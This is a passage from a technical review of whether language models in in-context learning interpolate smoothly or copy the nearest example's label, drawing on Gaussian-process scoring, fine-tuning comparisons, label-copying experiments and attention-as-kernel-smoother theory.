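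Their correction adds the same extra variance, τ², to every prediction under every kernel, with τ² set to make the answers most likely overall. This makes the widths more similar. In the worked case, adding 1 to both variances shrinks the ratio of the two standard deviations from 4.0 to 1.16. The score then depends more on how close the model's answer is to each kernel's mean. After the correction, the answers were more likely under smoother kernels for some functions, but short length scales still scored better than long ones.

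The claim that models are biased toward jagged functions therefore doesn't hold up. The bias toward short length scales is better supported, though the evidence comes from GPs with the same questionable settings. It suggests that the models' predictions depend mainly on the labels of nearby examples, or stay near the mean when no example is close. Both local interpolation and averaging a few neighbours fit that description.

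A high score under Matérn ½ also can't rule out copying. With 49 examples, neighbouring inputs are about 0.6 apart, and the scoring GP with a length scale of 8 has a standard deviation of about 0.19 halfway between them. This is larger than the typical spread of the labels, so a copied label, an interpolated value and a prediction of 0 would all get nearly the same score.

### Looking at whole curves

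Smoothness is a relation between the values at different inputs, so single answers contain little information about it. In *The Human Kernel*, Wilson, Dann and colleagues (2015) showed this in a simulation. They gave 20 data points to a Gaussian process with a known kernel, drew predicted curves of 20 values each from it, and tried to recover the kernel from those curves. They could recover the rapid variation from one curve, but needed several to recover the long-range trends as well.

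In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) collected whole curves from language models. In one test, they gave GPT-4o two examples, told it which families the function might belong to, and sampled 50 sets of answers. Even when the model answered each query separately, the answers formed coherent curves. Two examples barely constrain the shape, so the coherence must come from the model and the wording of the prompt. This is hard to reconcile with the model strongly expecting jagged functions, although a prompt that names smooth families encourages smooth answers.

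The prompt's wording clearly affected the curves across models. Naming the right family of functions brought the curves closer to the true one, and naming a wrong family moved them further from it. Warning the models that more than one function could fit the examples made the separately sampled answers more varied. The shape of the curve therefore depends partly on the prompt.

Wilson and colleagues' method needs all the values of a curve in one reply. It can't simply be applied to separate answers, because the random variation is independent from one answer to the next. Lei and Cooper also tested curves written in one reply and found them more coherent but less faithful to the examples, since each value also depended on the values already written. A tester could avoid this problem by averaging many separate answers at each query and comparing the averages with the mean curve of each kernel.

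### Do people prefer smoother functions?

Akata and colleagues contrast their result with a preference for smooth functions in people. They cite *Assessing the Perceived Predictability of Functions* (Schulz, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2015), but its 47 participants only rated how well they could predict a new point on each of 50 scatter plots, and did not predict any. Their ratings rose with smoothness (an average correlation of 0.36) and fell with noise (−0.24). This shows that people can recognise that smooth functions are easier to predict, not that they expect functions to be smooth.

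Voudouris and colleagues found that six Llama models made smaller errors on smoother functions, and they called the pattern human-like. This result has a similar problem, because any rule that relies on nearby labels, including copying, does better on smoother functions.

Wilson and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They showed people five points and seven curves that could explain them, and collected 200 rankings. The curve with the statistically best length scale came first in 37% of the rankings. Participants often chose smoother curves, but seldom more complex ones. All seven curves were smooth in the technical sense, so participants preferred long length scales, not the squared exponential kernel over Matérn ½.

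People also differ from one another. Little, Shiffrin and Laham (2024), in *Function estimation*, had 177 psychology students draw the function behind each of 24 noisy scatter plots. Some students drew the overall trend, while others followed the ups and downs of the points. When a plot had six points instead of 24, the drawings followed the points more closely, although fewer points give less reason to believe in the extra bends. Little and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which people learned a quadratic function and then had to extrapolate. Some continued the parabola, but others gave a value close to the output for the most similar input they had seen, much as a 1-NN rule would.

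The remaining difference is that length scales are short in models and long in people. This comparison is tentative because the models read numbers as text and were evaluated by likelihood scores, while the evidence from people comes from plotted curves and rankings. Scoring people's point predictions in the same way as the models' would be a fairer test.

### Training on smooth functions

Akata and colleagues next compared two methods of training Qwen-3 models on one-input functions. They drew these functions from the squared exponential kernel with a length scale of 8, under which the models' answers had been least likely. Using QLoRA, they froze the original weights and trained small matrices added to every layer.

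Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives the model the correct label for each prompt and makes that label's digits more probable. Reinforcement learning rewards the model's own answers. The version used here, Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to the same prompt, rewards each according to its distance from the noisy true value, and makes the better ones more probable. It divides the differences in reward by their spread within the group, so a group with misses of 0.02 and 0.03 can change the model as much as one with misses of 2 and 3.

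SFT trains the model to reproduce the whole distribution of noisy labels, while GRPO's reward favours the median of that distribution, which minimises the average error. A model that reproduced the distribution perfectly and sampled its answer from it would have an average error √2 times that of a model that reported the centre, because the sampled answer would contain noise of its own.

Both methods lowered the error on new functions towards the GP baseline, whatever the number of examples. A second reward based on log-likelihood led to the same conclusions, and training on functions with a length scale of 1 gave a broadly similar pattern. So adding a small number of weights can substantially improve how a model uses its examples. Since copying repeats the noise in one label, a model must combine several labels to get close to the GP baseline on such functions.

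### Does reinforcement learning generalise better?

SFT and GRPO had different effects on rough functions, which were in neither method's training data. Akata and colleagues take this as support for Chu and colleagues' (2025) claim that SFT memorises while reinforcement learning generalises. The table below shows the changes in average log-likelihood after 2,000 training steps, recalculated from the before and after values in Akata and colleagues' supplement. "Smooth" means squared exponential test functions and "rough" means Matérn ½. The scoring kernel is always the squared exponential, with the length scale shown.

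| Model and test functions | SFT, ℓ = 1 | SFT, ℓ = 8 | GRPO, ℓ = 1 | GRPO, ℓ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, smooth | +167 | +2,560 | +131 | +2,400 |
| 8B, rough | +32 | −950 | +178 | +1,250 |
| 14B, smooth | +26 | −190 | +16 | +180 |
| 14B, rough | −199 | −2,440 | +42 | +90 |

Two of the printed changes for the 14B model on smooth functions are wrong. The preprint lists the SFT change at a length scale of 8 as +190, but the score fell by 190, from −3,500 to −3,690. At a length scale of 4, it lists the GRPO change as +1,740, but the scores differ by 250.

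The corrected figures support part of the claim. GRPO raised the score in every condition, including those with rough functions. SFT lowered it on rough functions at length scales of 6 and 8 for the 8B model, and at every length scale for the 14B model.

But memorisation doesn't explain the 14B results well. After SFT, the model's answers on new functions of the kind it was trained on became less likely under the kernel that generated those functions, though the sign error hides this. Fitting the training functions too closely should have made them more likely. The model's score fell most under the smooth kernel on rough functions, where it should have risen if the model had learned to treat every function as smooth. A simpler guess is that SFT made some large misses more common, since these weigh heavily in the average. The mismatch in function variance could also be responsible.

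GRPO has an advantage for the 14B model partly because it changed the model little. At a length scale of 8, the model's score improved by 5% on smooth functions and 3% on rough ones. This would fit earlier work, cited in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), which found that models stay closer to their starting point under reinforcement learning than under SFT. That finding doesn't fit the 8B model, where GRPO's gains on smooth functions were almost as large as SFT's.

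The scores on rough functions are also a poor measure of generalisation. The best answers there follow the Matérn ½ prediction, so a model's answers could become more accurate and yet less likely under a squared exponential kernel. Average error on rough functions, over several training runs, would be a better measure.

Recent work on reasoning tasks has also weakened the general claim. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* reports that ordinary SFT can match or beat reinforcement learning when the training data are suitable. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that the experiments behind the claim used widely varying conditions. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models and gave SFT as many sampled solutions as reinforcement learning had used. SFT then generalised equally well, and it did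 better with a carefully mixed dataset.

Akata and colleagues trained on a single kernel at a time and compared the methods after equal numbers of steps, although GRPO scores several answers per prompt. Training only on smooth functions does not reward a model for recognizing rough ones. Supervised training on a mixture of kernels would show whether the losses on rough functions come from the method or from the narrow training data.

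## When models do copy

The clearest evidence that language models copy comes from tasks whose labels are words. In some of these tasks, the model gives the label of the closest example instead of the answer it would otherwise give. How often this happens depends on the model, its training and how closely the example matches the query.

### Near-identical examples

Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022) named the copying effect in *Z-ICL*. They had two older models, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion), classify product reviews as "great" or "terrible".

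In their illustration, the query is a review of a player that "may be really cool" but isn't worth the price, and the closest of three examples also complains about the price. The model answers "great" when that example is wrongly labeled "great", and "terrible" when it is correctly labeled "terrible". The other two examples have one label of each kind, so changing the closest example's label also changes the majority label, and the model could be following either one.

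Their main experiment is more convincing. They put an example identical to the query in the prompt, with either the right or the wrong label, and counted how often the model's answer matched that label:

| Label on the identical example | GPT-J | GPT-NeoX |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90.8% | 94.2% |
| Incorrect | 73.9% | 81.7% |

The first row reflects both copying and ordinary competence, since a model that ignored the identical example would often give the right label anyway. Suppose a model copies right and wrong labels with the same probability c, and otherwise answers correctly with probability a. It then matches a correct label with probability c + (1 − c)a and an incorrect one with probability c + (1 − c)(1 − a). These add up to 1 + c. Under these assumptions, GPT-J copied the identical example's label about 65% of the time and GPT-NeoX about 76%.

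The scoring method may have inflated these figures. Lyu and colleagues used "channel" scoring, which compares how probable the review's text is after each label, rather than how probable each label is after the review. If a text has already appeared after "great", that repetition alone probably makes the text more likely after "great".

Examples similar to the query lowered accuracy when their labels were random. GPT-J classified 73.2% of the product reviews correctly without any examples. With randomly labeled examples in the prompt, it scored 77.8% when the sentences were chosen at random but only 62.1% when they were the ones most similar to the query.

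Lyu and colleagues reduced the damage in two ways. They replaced each close match with the sentence next to it in the source text, which tends to be on the same subject without repeating the content. They also changed the labels in the examples to synonyms, such as "good" for "great", so the model could not repeat a label as its answer. With ordinary scoring, the two changes together raised GPT-J's accuracy on a set of film reviews from 66.1% to 82.6%.

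When Lyu and colleagues picked examples at random, wrong labels made little difference. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, found that this does not hold for larger models and longer prompts. On the same film reviews, with about 140 examples in the prompt, randomising the labels lowered LLaMa-2-70B's accuracy by 34.8 percentage points. This doesn't show which labels the model relied on, because random labels would lower accuracy whether the model copied the nearest example's label or pooled many labels.

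Kossen and colleagues also reversed the labels consistently, calling every positive text negative and vice versa. The models learned the reversed labels to some extent, but remained less certain of them than of normal labels, even in the longest prompts. A label in the prompt thus seems to influence the model less when it contradicts what the model learned in training.

### Why class labels favour copying

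The same rule can look different in numeric and classification tasks because a model can average 100 and 140 but not "great" and "terrible". Suppose a model weights each example based on its distance from the query. If the labels are numbers, it answers with their weighted average. If they are classes, it adds up the weights for each label and answers with the label that has the highest total.

At query 18 in the worked example, the line between the neighbours gives the nearer label a weight of 0.8, so the answer is 132. If the labels at 10 and 20 were "low" and "high" instead of 100 and 140, the answer would be "high", the label of the nearest example. The answer would switch at the midpoint between 10 and 20, as it does under the 1-NN rule. A model that interpolates between numbers could therefore appear to be only copying when it classifies.

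Copying also causes less error in classification than in regression. Between inputs 10 and 20 the line rises by 4 per unit, and a query is on average 2.5 units from the nearer example, so a model that copies misses by 10 on average. With class labels and no noise, it makes an error only when the query and its nearest example belong to different classes, which happens only near class boundaries. Training on text with many class-like answers would therefore provide less training signal for learning a more refined method.

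For the same reason, the identical-example test would be weak evidence of copying if the labels were numbers. At query 20, a 1-NN copier answers 140, and so does a model that interpolates linearly between neighbours. The test measures how strongly a model relies on the closest example, and both rules rely on it. Separating them requires a query that lies between examples, or a task in which applying a rule and copying an example give different answers. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) takes the second approach. Its prompts supply a set of mappings, and applying them gives a different answer from copying a similar example.

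### Text classification with similar examples

*The Alchemy of Thought* (Narnoli and Surdeanu, 2026) offers evidence on how much models rely on the closest example when it is merely similar to the query. The study compared three language models with standard classifiers on six text datasets. For each query, a retrieval program found the 1, 10, 20 or 30 most similar training texts. The language model received these texts as examples, and a k-NN rule and logistic regression used the same ones.

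They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 if two methods always give the same label and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would produce. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini and k-NN:

| Dataset | Kappa, 1 example | Kappa, 10 examples | Accuracy of 1-NN | Accuracy of GPT-4o-mini, 1 example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (topics) | 0.82 | 0.87 | 85% | 83% |
| News Category (topics) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 80% | 86% |
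| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.37 | 0.44 | 68% | 92% |
| Implicit Prompts (offensive or not) | 0.30 | 0.33 | 69% | 74% |
| SemEval-2019 (sentiment) | 0.17 | 0.30 | 39% | 58% |
| AuTexTification (human or machine text) | 0.16 | 0.09 | 54% | 52% |

The one-example column is the most relevant to copying. With a single example in the prompt, a 1-NN rule always repeats that example's label, so agreement with the rule measures how often the model gave that label.

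If the two classes of film review are about equally common, the two accuracies and the kappa imply that GPT-4o-mini gave the example's label about 94% of the time when that label was right for the query and about 13% of the time when it was wrong. The calculation used for the identical reviews then gives a copying rate below 10%. GPT-J and GPT-NeoX copied far more often, but their test used identical texts, so the difference can't be attributed to the newer model alone.

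On AG News, GPT-4o-mini may have copied more. Similar arithmetic suggests that when the nearest example's label was wrong for the query, the model gave the same wrong label between a quarter and three fifths of the time. Copying probably doesn't explain all of these matches. A story about an oil company's dealings with a foreign government could pass for business or world news, so the model and the nearest-example method might independently make the same mistake.

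With ten examples, the comparison no longer tests for copying. The k-NN rule predicts the most common label among the ten closest training texts, which are also the ten examples in the prompt. A model can make the same prediction without relying especially on the closest example.

Narnoli and Surdeanu conclude that the language models behave slightly more like k-NN than like logistic regression, but the difference is too small to rely on. On samples of 50 texts per dataset, with ten examples in each prompt, GPT-4o-mini had an average kappa of 0.49 with k-NN and 0.48 with logistic regression. With 20 examples, Llama-3.1-8B agreed more with logistic regression (0.61 against 0.56). The two classifiers also used different information, since the retrieval program chose neighbours by the meaning of whole sentences and logistic regression used weighted word counts.

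Agreement was lowest on some of the datasets where the examples had little to do with the query. A human annotator judged the nearest example relevant for only 20% of queries on SemEval-2019, compared with 90% on AG News. Narnoli and Surdeanu suggest that when the examples are of little use, language models rely on what they learned in training, which simple classifiers can't do. This would explain why GPT-4o-mini was much more accurate than 1-NN on SemEval-2019.

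The explanation is plausible, but the statistical evidence for it is weak. Across the six datasets, relevance and agreement correlated at 0.56 with one example and 0.80 with 20. Neither correlation is significant at the usual 5% level, which requires a value above about 0.81 when there are only six points. Implicit Prompts also doesn't fit the pattern. The annotator found 96% of its nearest examples relevant, but GPT-4o-mini's kappa with 1-NN was only 0.19 on those texts. Narnoli and Surdeanu acknowledge that they have not shown a causal link, and propose testing for one by giving the same model good and bad examples from the same dataset.

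### Fine-tuning can encourage blind copying

Developers sometimes fine-tune a model on prompts that contain examples, so that it learns both a task and how to use new examples later. *Contrast Matters* (Malu, Malu and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of examples during this training affects how much the model copies afterwards. The researchers trained four open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, mainly on translation from English into German, Hindi, Tamil and Lithuanian.

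Models trained with random examples made little use of close matches at test time, and their accuracy was nearly the same whether or not the prompt contained one. Models trained with the most similar examples did use close matches, but they translated less well without one and were slightly more likely to copy.

For example, a Qwen model asked to translate a sentence about adverse reactions in clinical trials instead copied the Lithuanian for "Each tablet contains 121.3 mg lactose" word for word from an example. A small Llama model asked to translate a sentence about the Iraq Study Group's report copied the Tamil for a sentence about a fire at an Iraqi prison. The two English sentences had only the word "Iraq" in common.

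To measure the tendency, Malu and colleagues built prompts with one paraphrase of the query and several unrelated examples, then shuffled the translations so that every source sentence had the wrong one. A model that follows the closest example would output the translation paired with the paraphrase. The copy score excludes that translation and measures how closely the output resembles any of the others. It therefore measures copying regardless of the query, almost the opposite of a 1-NN rule. The score stayed higher during training with similar examples than under the other methods.

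They argue that if every example in every training prompt is similar to the query, the model never has to learn which ones to ignore. To prevent this, they train on a mix of prompts. Half contain random examples, a quarter contain the most similar ones, and a quarter contain one similar example among random ones. In a tenth of the prompts of the first two kinds, they replace one example with a paraphrase of the query and its correct translation. The models trained this way did well with and without close matches, and their copy score fell during training.

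The paraphrases matter most when an example is very similar to the query. A mixture of all-random and all-similar prompts, without paraphrases, worked as well as the full recipe when the examples had low or medium similarity to the query, but worse when similarity was high. When Malu and colleagues removed the paraphrases from their recipe, the two methods did equally well. Putting one similar example among random ones therefore made no visible difference in this test, perhaps because even the "most similar" examples varied in how close they were to the query.

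Near-copies in training are not harmful in themselves, either. *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling* (2025) trained transformers on sequences of images and labels, and found that in-context learning became strong and stable when the sequences included exact copies of the query. Exact copies make it easy for a model to learn to look up a matching example. But Malu and colleagues added paraphrases to the training pool and always picked the closest examples, so every training prompt contained a near-copy, and the model did very badly on queries without one.

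### Forecasting by copying the past

Some of the best evidence on how well copying can work comes from models that forecast series of numbers rather than text. These models learn from large collections of measurements, such as weather or traffic records, and then continue series they have never seen.

In *Context Parroting*, Zhang and Gilpin (2025) noticed that Amazon's time-series model Chronos often forecasts by repeating an earlier part of the series. They turned this into a simple algorithm, which takes the last D values of the series, finds the closest match of the same length earlier in the series, and copies the values that followed it.

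In the series 2, 5, 9, 4, 2.1, 5.2, with D = 2, the last two values are 2.1 and 5.2, and the closest earlier pair is 2 and 5. The values 9 and 4 followed that pair, so the forecast begins with them. If the algorithm reaches the end of the series, it repeats the copied stretch.

This is a 1-NN rule in which each stretch of D values is an input and the values after it are its label. An older forecasting method, simplex projection, takes a weighted average of what followed several matching stretches, much like a kernel smoother. Another older method fits a local straight-line model to the nearest matches.

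Zhang and Gilpin tested the algorithm on 135 chaotic systems, in which small differences grow quickly and long-range prediction is impossible. With 512 past values to work from, copying had a lower average error than all six large forecasting models in the comparison. It also reproduced the long-run behaviour of the systems better. They then tried four other kinds of data. The table gives the mean absolute error over 50 steps for copying and two of the models:

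| Data | Copying | Chronos | Moirai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated turbulent flow | 0.403 | 0.431 | 0.382 |
| Heart recordings | 0.624 | 0.873 | 0.684 |
| Electronic circuits | 0.083 | 0.111 | 0.213 |
| Simulated coupled oscillators | 0.004 | 0.072 | 0.004 |

Copying was best on the circuits and the heart recordings, though it fell to third on the heart recordings when scored by mean squared error. It tied for best on the oscillators and came third on turbulence, where Time-MoE was among the methods that beat it.

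These scores don't show that the models copy, because several of them lost by drifting towards the average of the series and missing its swings, which is cruder than copying. Zhang and Gilpin attribute the difference between models partly to training. Time-MoE and TimesFM were trained to minimise squared error, which favours predicting an average when the future is uncertain. Chronos sorts values into bins and predicts the next bin, as a language model predicts a token. The bins are in effect classes, so a forecast that repeats one plausible past can score better than one that averages several.

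Copying works better on longer series because they contain closer matches. The distance to the best match is proportional to L^(−1/d), where L is the length of the series and d is the number of dimensions that the system's path effectively fills. If d is 2, making the series four times as long halves the distance. The same relation holds, with d = 1, in the test with number pairs, where doubling the number of inputs halves the average distance to the nearest example. Chronos did better than pure copying on short series, probably because it can also continue a local trend.

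### The nearest example or the most recent one?

A model can also copy by repeating the last label in the prompt, regardless of which example resembles the query. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (Rostami, 2026) measures this in models that read both images and text, using a copy rate that counts only answers matching the most recent example's label.

In one test, Qwen2-VL-2B sorted photographs into four classes. It was right 94% of the time without examples but only 43% of the time with a single, correctly labelled example, whose label it copied 83% of the time. That copy rate is consistent with the 43% accuracy. A random example has the same class as the query a quarter of the time, and copying its label then gives the right answer. If the model was also right in the 17% of cases where it didn't copy, its accuracy would be about 25% + 17% = 42%.

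But when the prompt contains only one example, that example is both the most recent and the nearest. The 83% figure therefore shows that the model copied, but not whether its rule was to copy the most recent example or the nearest one.

With more examples, the copy rate fell to between 35% and 42%. Chance is 25%, because there are four labels. If the model sometimes copied the last label and its other answers didn't depend on that label, these rates mean it copied on about 13% to 23% of queries. That would lower its accuracy from 94% to about 80%, but its accuracy was between 44% and 61%. Rostami attributes almost all the lost accuracy to copying the most recent label. That holds for one example, but with several examples most of the loss must have another cause.

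The nearest-neighbour rule is unlikely to be that cause. When Rostami shuffled the labels among the examples, accuracy hardly changed. A model that copied the label of the most similar photograph would have done much worse, because that photograph would usually have carried the wrong label.

Qwen2-VL-7B, from the same family, still classified 79% of the photographs correctly with 16 examples, down from 96% with none. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 88% to 12% with four examples. Always repeating the last label would score about 25%, so that alone may not explain the drop, though the test used at most 40 queries.

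Text models also give more weight to recent examples. Kossen and colleagues gave models equal numbers of examples with normal and reversed labels, and changed only the order. The models' answers leaned towards whichever kind of label came last. A 1-NN copier would have shown no preference, because the example closest to the query was equally likely to be in either half. The result shows a preference for the later part of the prompt, but doesn't mean that the models repeated the very last label.

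Recency can't explain every copy either. Malu and colleagues printed two faulty translations, each from a prompt with five examples. The Qwen model copied the first example, and the Llama model copied the third.

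## How attention can produce both behaviours

A transformer combines information from different parts of its prompt through attention, which computes weighted averages. If the weights are spread over several examples, their labels blend, but if nearly all the weight falls on one example, its label passes through almost unchanged. Attention can therefore average or copy, depending on how quickly the weights fall off with distance from the query.

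### From attention to a kernel smoother

An attention layer computes three vectors (lists of numbers) for each position in the prompt: a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. At the position where the answer is due, the layer multiplies the query vector q by the key vector kᵢ of each position and turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. This conversion is the softmax function:

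wᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ)

The output is the weighted sum of the value vectors, Σ wᵢvᵢ. Suppose each value vector holds the label yᵢ of one example, and exp(q · kᵢ) depends only on how close that example's input xᵢ is to the query x. If K(x, xᵢ) stands for this closeness, the output is

ŷ = Σ yᵢ K(x, xᵢ) / Σ K(x, xᵢ)

This is a kernel smoother, a method that Nadaraya and Watson published in 1964. ("Kernel" here means a rule for weighting examples, which need not be the covariance kernel of a GP.)

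Santos, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression*, make the link exact for query and key vectors of length 1. For such vectors, half the squared distance between q and k equals 1 − q · k, so dividing the scores by h² gives weights proportional to

exp(−|kᵢ − q|² / 2h²)

These are bell-curve weights of width h. Transformers conventionally divide the scores by the square root of the vectors' dimension, which makes h about 3.4 for vectors of 128 numbers. If the vectors have length 1, they are never more than 2 apart, so the largest weight exceeds the smallest by at most 19% and the output is close to a plain mean. To copy the nearest example, a layer needs longer vectors, which have the same effect as a smaller h.

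The worked example shows what h does. Here the distance d is simply the difference between inputs, and the weights are exp(−d²/2h²) before scaling. The first three columns of weights are for query 18:

| Width h | Label at 0 | Label at 10 | Label at 20 | Answer at 18 | Answer at 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 139.98 | 140.0 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.231 | 0.768 | 130.7 | 139.9 |
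| 10 | 0.104 | 0.381 | 0.515 | 117.5 | 131.8 |
| 100 | 0.330 | 0.334 | 0.335 | 103.5 | 103.8 |

At h = 2 the smoother effectively copies the nearest label, and at h = 100 it returns nearly the mean of all labels. At h = 5 it blends two labels at query 18 but copies one at query 30, because bell-curve weights fall off faster at greater distances from the query.

The spacing of the examples matters as much as the smoother's width, h. With 49 examples between 0 and 29, a smoother with h = 2 reduces noise about as much as an equal average of 12 labels. When the examples are 10 apart, the same smoother copies the nearest label. A model could therefore copy in short prompts and average in long ones without changing its mechanism.

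Softmax gives every example some weight, so it can approach the 1-NN rule but never reach it. If 49 other examples have equal scores, the nearest example needs a score 8.5 higher than theirs to get 99% of the weight. Santos and colleagues also cover variants that set small weights to exactly zero. Keeping only the k highest-scoring examples and weighting them equally gives a k-NN average, which is the 1-NN rule when k = 1.

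### Averaging numbers or averaging tokens

The table assumes that the value vectors hold labels as quantities. In a language model, they might hold token identities instead. Weights of 0.23 on 100 and 0.77 on 140 would then make those answers 23% and 77% probable, and the model would never write 130.7. At temperature 0, it would always answer 140. If the value vectors held logarithms of the labels, the same weights would give 129.4.

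Attention weights alone can't show whether a model interpolates. A researcher also has to find out what the attention layer averages and how later layers turn the result into digits.

The measure of closeness can also differ from ordinary distance. *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) points out that a classical kernel smoother uses only the distance between inputs, whereas attention learns its similarity measure using the labels. The similarity ratings that Marjieh and colleagues collected suggest that a language model's learned measure might well mix numerical size with shared digits.

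### How training sets the sharpness

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *One-Layer Transformer Provably Learns One-Nearest Neighbor In Context*, proved that gradient descent can turn a single softmax attention layer into a 1-NN copier. The proof needs several assumptions:

- The example inputs and the query are independent random points, spread evenly over a sphere.
- The labels are uncorrelated with one another and tell the layer nothing about the inputs. Random labels of +1 and −1 qualify.
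- The value matrix stays fixed, so labels pass straight into the average. Training changes only a single matrix that combines the query and key calculations.
- That matrix starts at zero, apart from one negative entry that keeps the query's own blank label out of the average.
- Each training step uses the exact average gradient over all possible prompts, and the prompts contain enough examples for the dimension of the inputs.

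Under these conditions, training changes only two numbers. One sets the sharpness of the attention weights, and the other suppresses the query's own position. As both grow without limit, the error falls to zero. The sharpness grows only roughly as the logarithm of the number of training steps, so a layer with finite training still blends labels when two examples are almost equally close to the query. Li and colleagues also show that the layer stays close to the 1-NN rule on other kinds of data if the nearest example is closer by a clear margin than any example with a different label.

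In simulations with 16 to 64 examples, the layer also learned the rule from random starting weights and small batches, so the special starting point isn't essential. The training target is a more important restriction, because the layer was trained to output the nearest example's label. The theorem therefore shows that attention can learn to copy when copying is the right answer, but not that a network trained to predict real functions would copy.

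Collins, Parulekar and colleagues (2024) analysed a similar layer, trained to predict the true value of the function, in *In-Context Learning with Transformers*. A larger width averages out more noise but also blurs the function more, so training settles on a compromise. The best width is smaller for steeper functions and for prompts with more examples, and larger for noisier labels. The best layer averages every label equally if all the training functions are constant, and uses only the nearest example if they change very rapidly.

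The width can't adjust to a new prompt after training. Collins and colleagues tested layers on cosine functions. A layer trained on straight-line functions of the right steepness did well, but layers trained on cosines ten times too steep or too shallow did much worse. A single layer like this couldn't suit both length scales in the GP test. A language model has many attention heads (separate attention units within each layer), so it could in principle use different widths for different prompts.

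Collins and colleagues also proved, for noise-free labels or prompts with two examples, that the layer learns to ignore input directions that never affect the labels in training. Irrelevant features mislead ordinary neighbour rules, and ignoring these directions avoids that problem. But this only works if the same directions are irrelevant in every task. In Lin's test with irrelevant features, the language model had to work out from 20 examples which features mattered, and a fixed similarity measure can't do that.

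### Evidence from a model trained on text

In *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue that a model trained on ordinary text could also learn a kernel smoother. They assume that the training text comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models, processes that move between unseen states and produce a token in each. Under this assumption, as the number of examples in the prompt grows, the ideal prediction approaches the kernel smoother's prediction, up to an error that depends on how far the task differs from the training text.

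Han and colleagues then examined attention in GPT-J, which copied labels often in Lyu and colleagues' test. It has 28 layers with 16 attention heads each. On film reviews, some of its attention went to the positions that hold the examples' labels. For each head, they took a weighted vote of the examples' labels, using the head's attention to each example as the weight. The best head's vote matched GPT-J's answer 89.2% of the time and the correct answer 86.4%.

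Some of this match is expected because both predictions are usually right. GPT-J was right on 89.6% of reviews, and two classifiers that accurate would agree about 79% of the time if their errors were unrelated. The observed match is higher, which supports the kernel account. However, the head was the best of 448, and a match doesn't show that GPT-J's answer depends on that head. A stronger test would change the head's output and check whether the answer changes.

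The evidence outside film reviews is weaker. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the best match was 62.8%. Han and colleagues also report that the kernel vote was 97.4% accurate on this task, compared with 38.3% for GPT-J. Two methods with those accuracies can agree on at most 41% of the texts, so the match and the accuracies must come from different heads or samples, or one of the figures is wrong.

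The internal vectors also fit the account. Linear readouts could recover an example's label from value vectors and what GPT-J would predict after that example's text from key vectors. The heads whose votes matched best also tended to give more attention to examples for which GPT-J would make predictions similar to those for the query, though the correlations were modest.

Han and colleagues acknowledge that a kernel smoother can't explain why the order of the examples matters, since an average is the same in any order, or why random labels sometimes do little harm. Their account also doesn't settle how models handle numerical labels. The formula averages indicators of which label each example has, so it produces a vote between labels. If the labels were 100 and 140, it would predict a mixture of copies, with no probability on the numbers in between.

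### Induction heads and near matches

The induction heads that Olsson and colleagues studied are a sharper version of the same idea. The mechanism uses two attention heads in different layers. The first records, at each position, which token came just before. The second attends to a position whose record matches the current token and raises the probability of the token at that position. In the text "20 140 10 100 20", the record at 140 contains 20. When 20 appears again, the circuit matches it to that record and predicts 140.

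If the last number were 18, an exact matcher would find no match. To handle a near match, the circuit needs key and query vectors that place 18 closer to 20 than to 10. In prompts like the worked example, words also separate each input from its label, so an earlier layer must carry the input across those words. If the tokenizer splits the number, the model must combine its tokens first. With these additions, the circuit would be a 1-NN copier. To interpolate, it would also need less sharp attention weights and value vectors whose average represents a number in between.

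*Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling* explains that the matching step is hard to learn because neither head is useful without the other, so training gives little signal for improving either one first. Exact copies of the query let the first head form despite this. Without these copies, networks learned in context from simple handwritten characters but failed on three more complex image collections.

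Text contains many exact repetitions, which may help language models learn exact matching. Numerical closeness is harder to learn because it depends on the size of the numbers and not just on shared digits. Pesut's letter substitution and the later similarity tests suggest that models learn it at least partly.

### Answers outside the range of the labels

An average of labels with non-negative weights always lies between the smallest and largest label. With labels of 70, 100 and 140, no width can therefore give the least-squares answer of 173.3 at query 30. This limit applies to any single softmax average of the labels, whatever similarity measure it uses.

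Raising one label never lowers a softmax average of the labels, though it can lower the prediction of a least-squares line. If tests that change one label at a time show that raising a label reliably lowers the model's answer, the model must be doing more than averaging, even if its answer lies between two labels.

Linear attention is one way to avoid this limit. It omits the softmax and uses the scores directly as weights, even when they are negative. *Transformers are Minimax Optimal Nonparametric In-Context Learners* (Kim, Nakamaki and Suzuki, 2024) studies a deep network that feeds into one linear attention layer. That layer is equivalent to one step of gradient descent on a linear regression.

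In the worked example, that single step can give the least-squares answer exactly. Measured from their means, the inputs are −10, 0 and 10, the labels are −33.3, −3.3 and 36.7, and the query, 30, becomes 20. Multiplying each label by its input and adding the results gives 700. Multiplying by 20 and dividing by 200, the sum of the squared inputs, gives 70, and adding back the mean label gives 173.3. But the divisor depends on how spread out the inputs are, so a layer with fixed weights would have to use a value that suits typical prompts.

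Several softmax layers in sequence can also exceed the limit. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) describes a softmax layer in classification tasks as taking a step of gradient descent with a learned kernel width. Suppose a first average with h = 5 gives 139.9 at query 30 and 73.6, 101.1 and 135.2 at the example inputs. The errors at those inputs, labels minus predictions, are −3.6, −1.1 and +4.8. A second layer that averages these errors with the same weights adds 4.8 at query 30. The total, 144.7, is above every label in the prompt but still far below the least-squares line.

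### What transformers trained on regression can do

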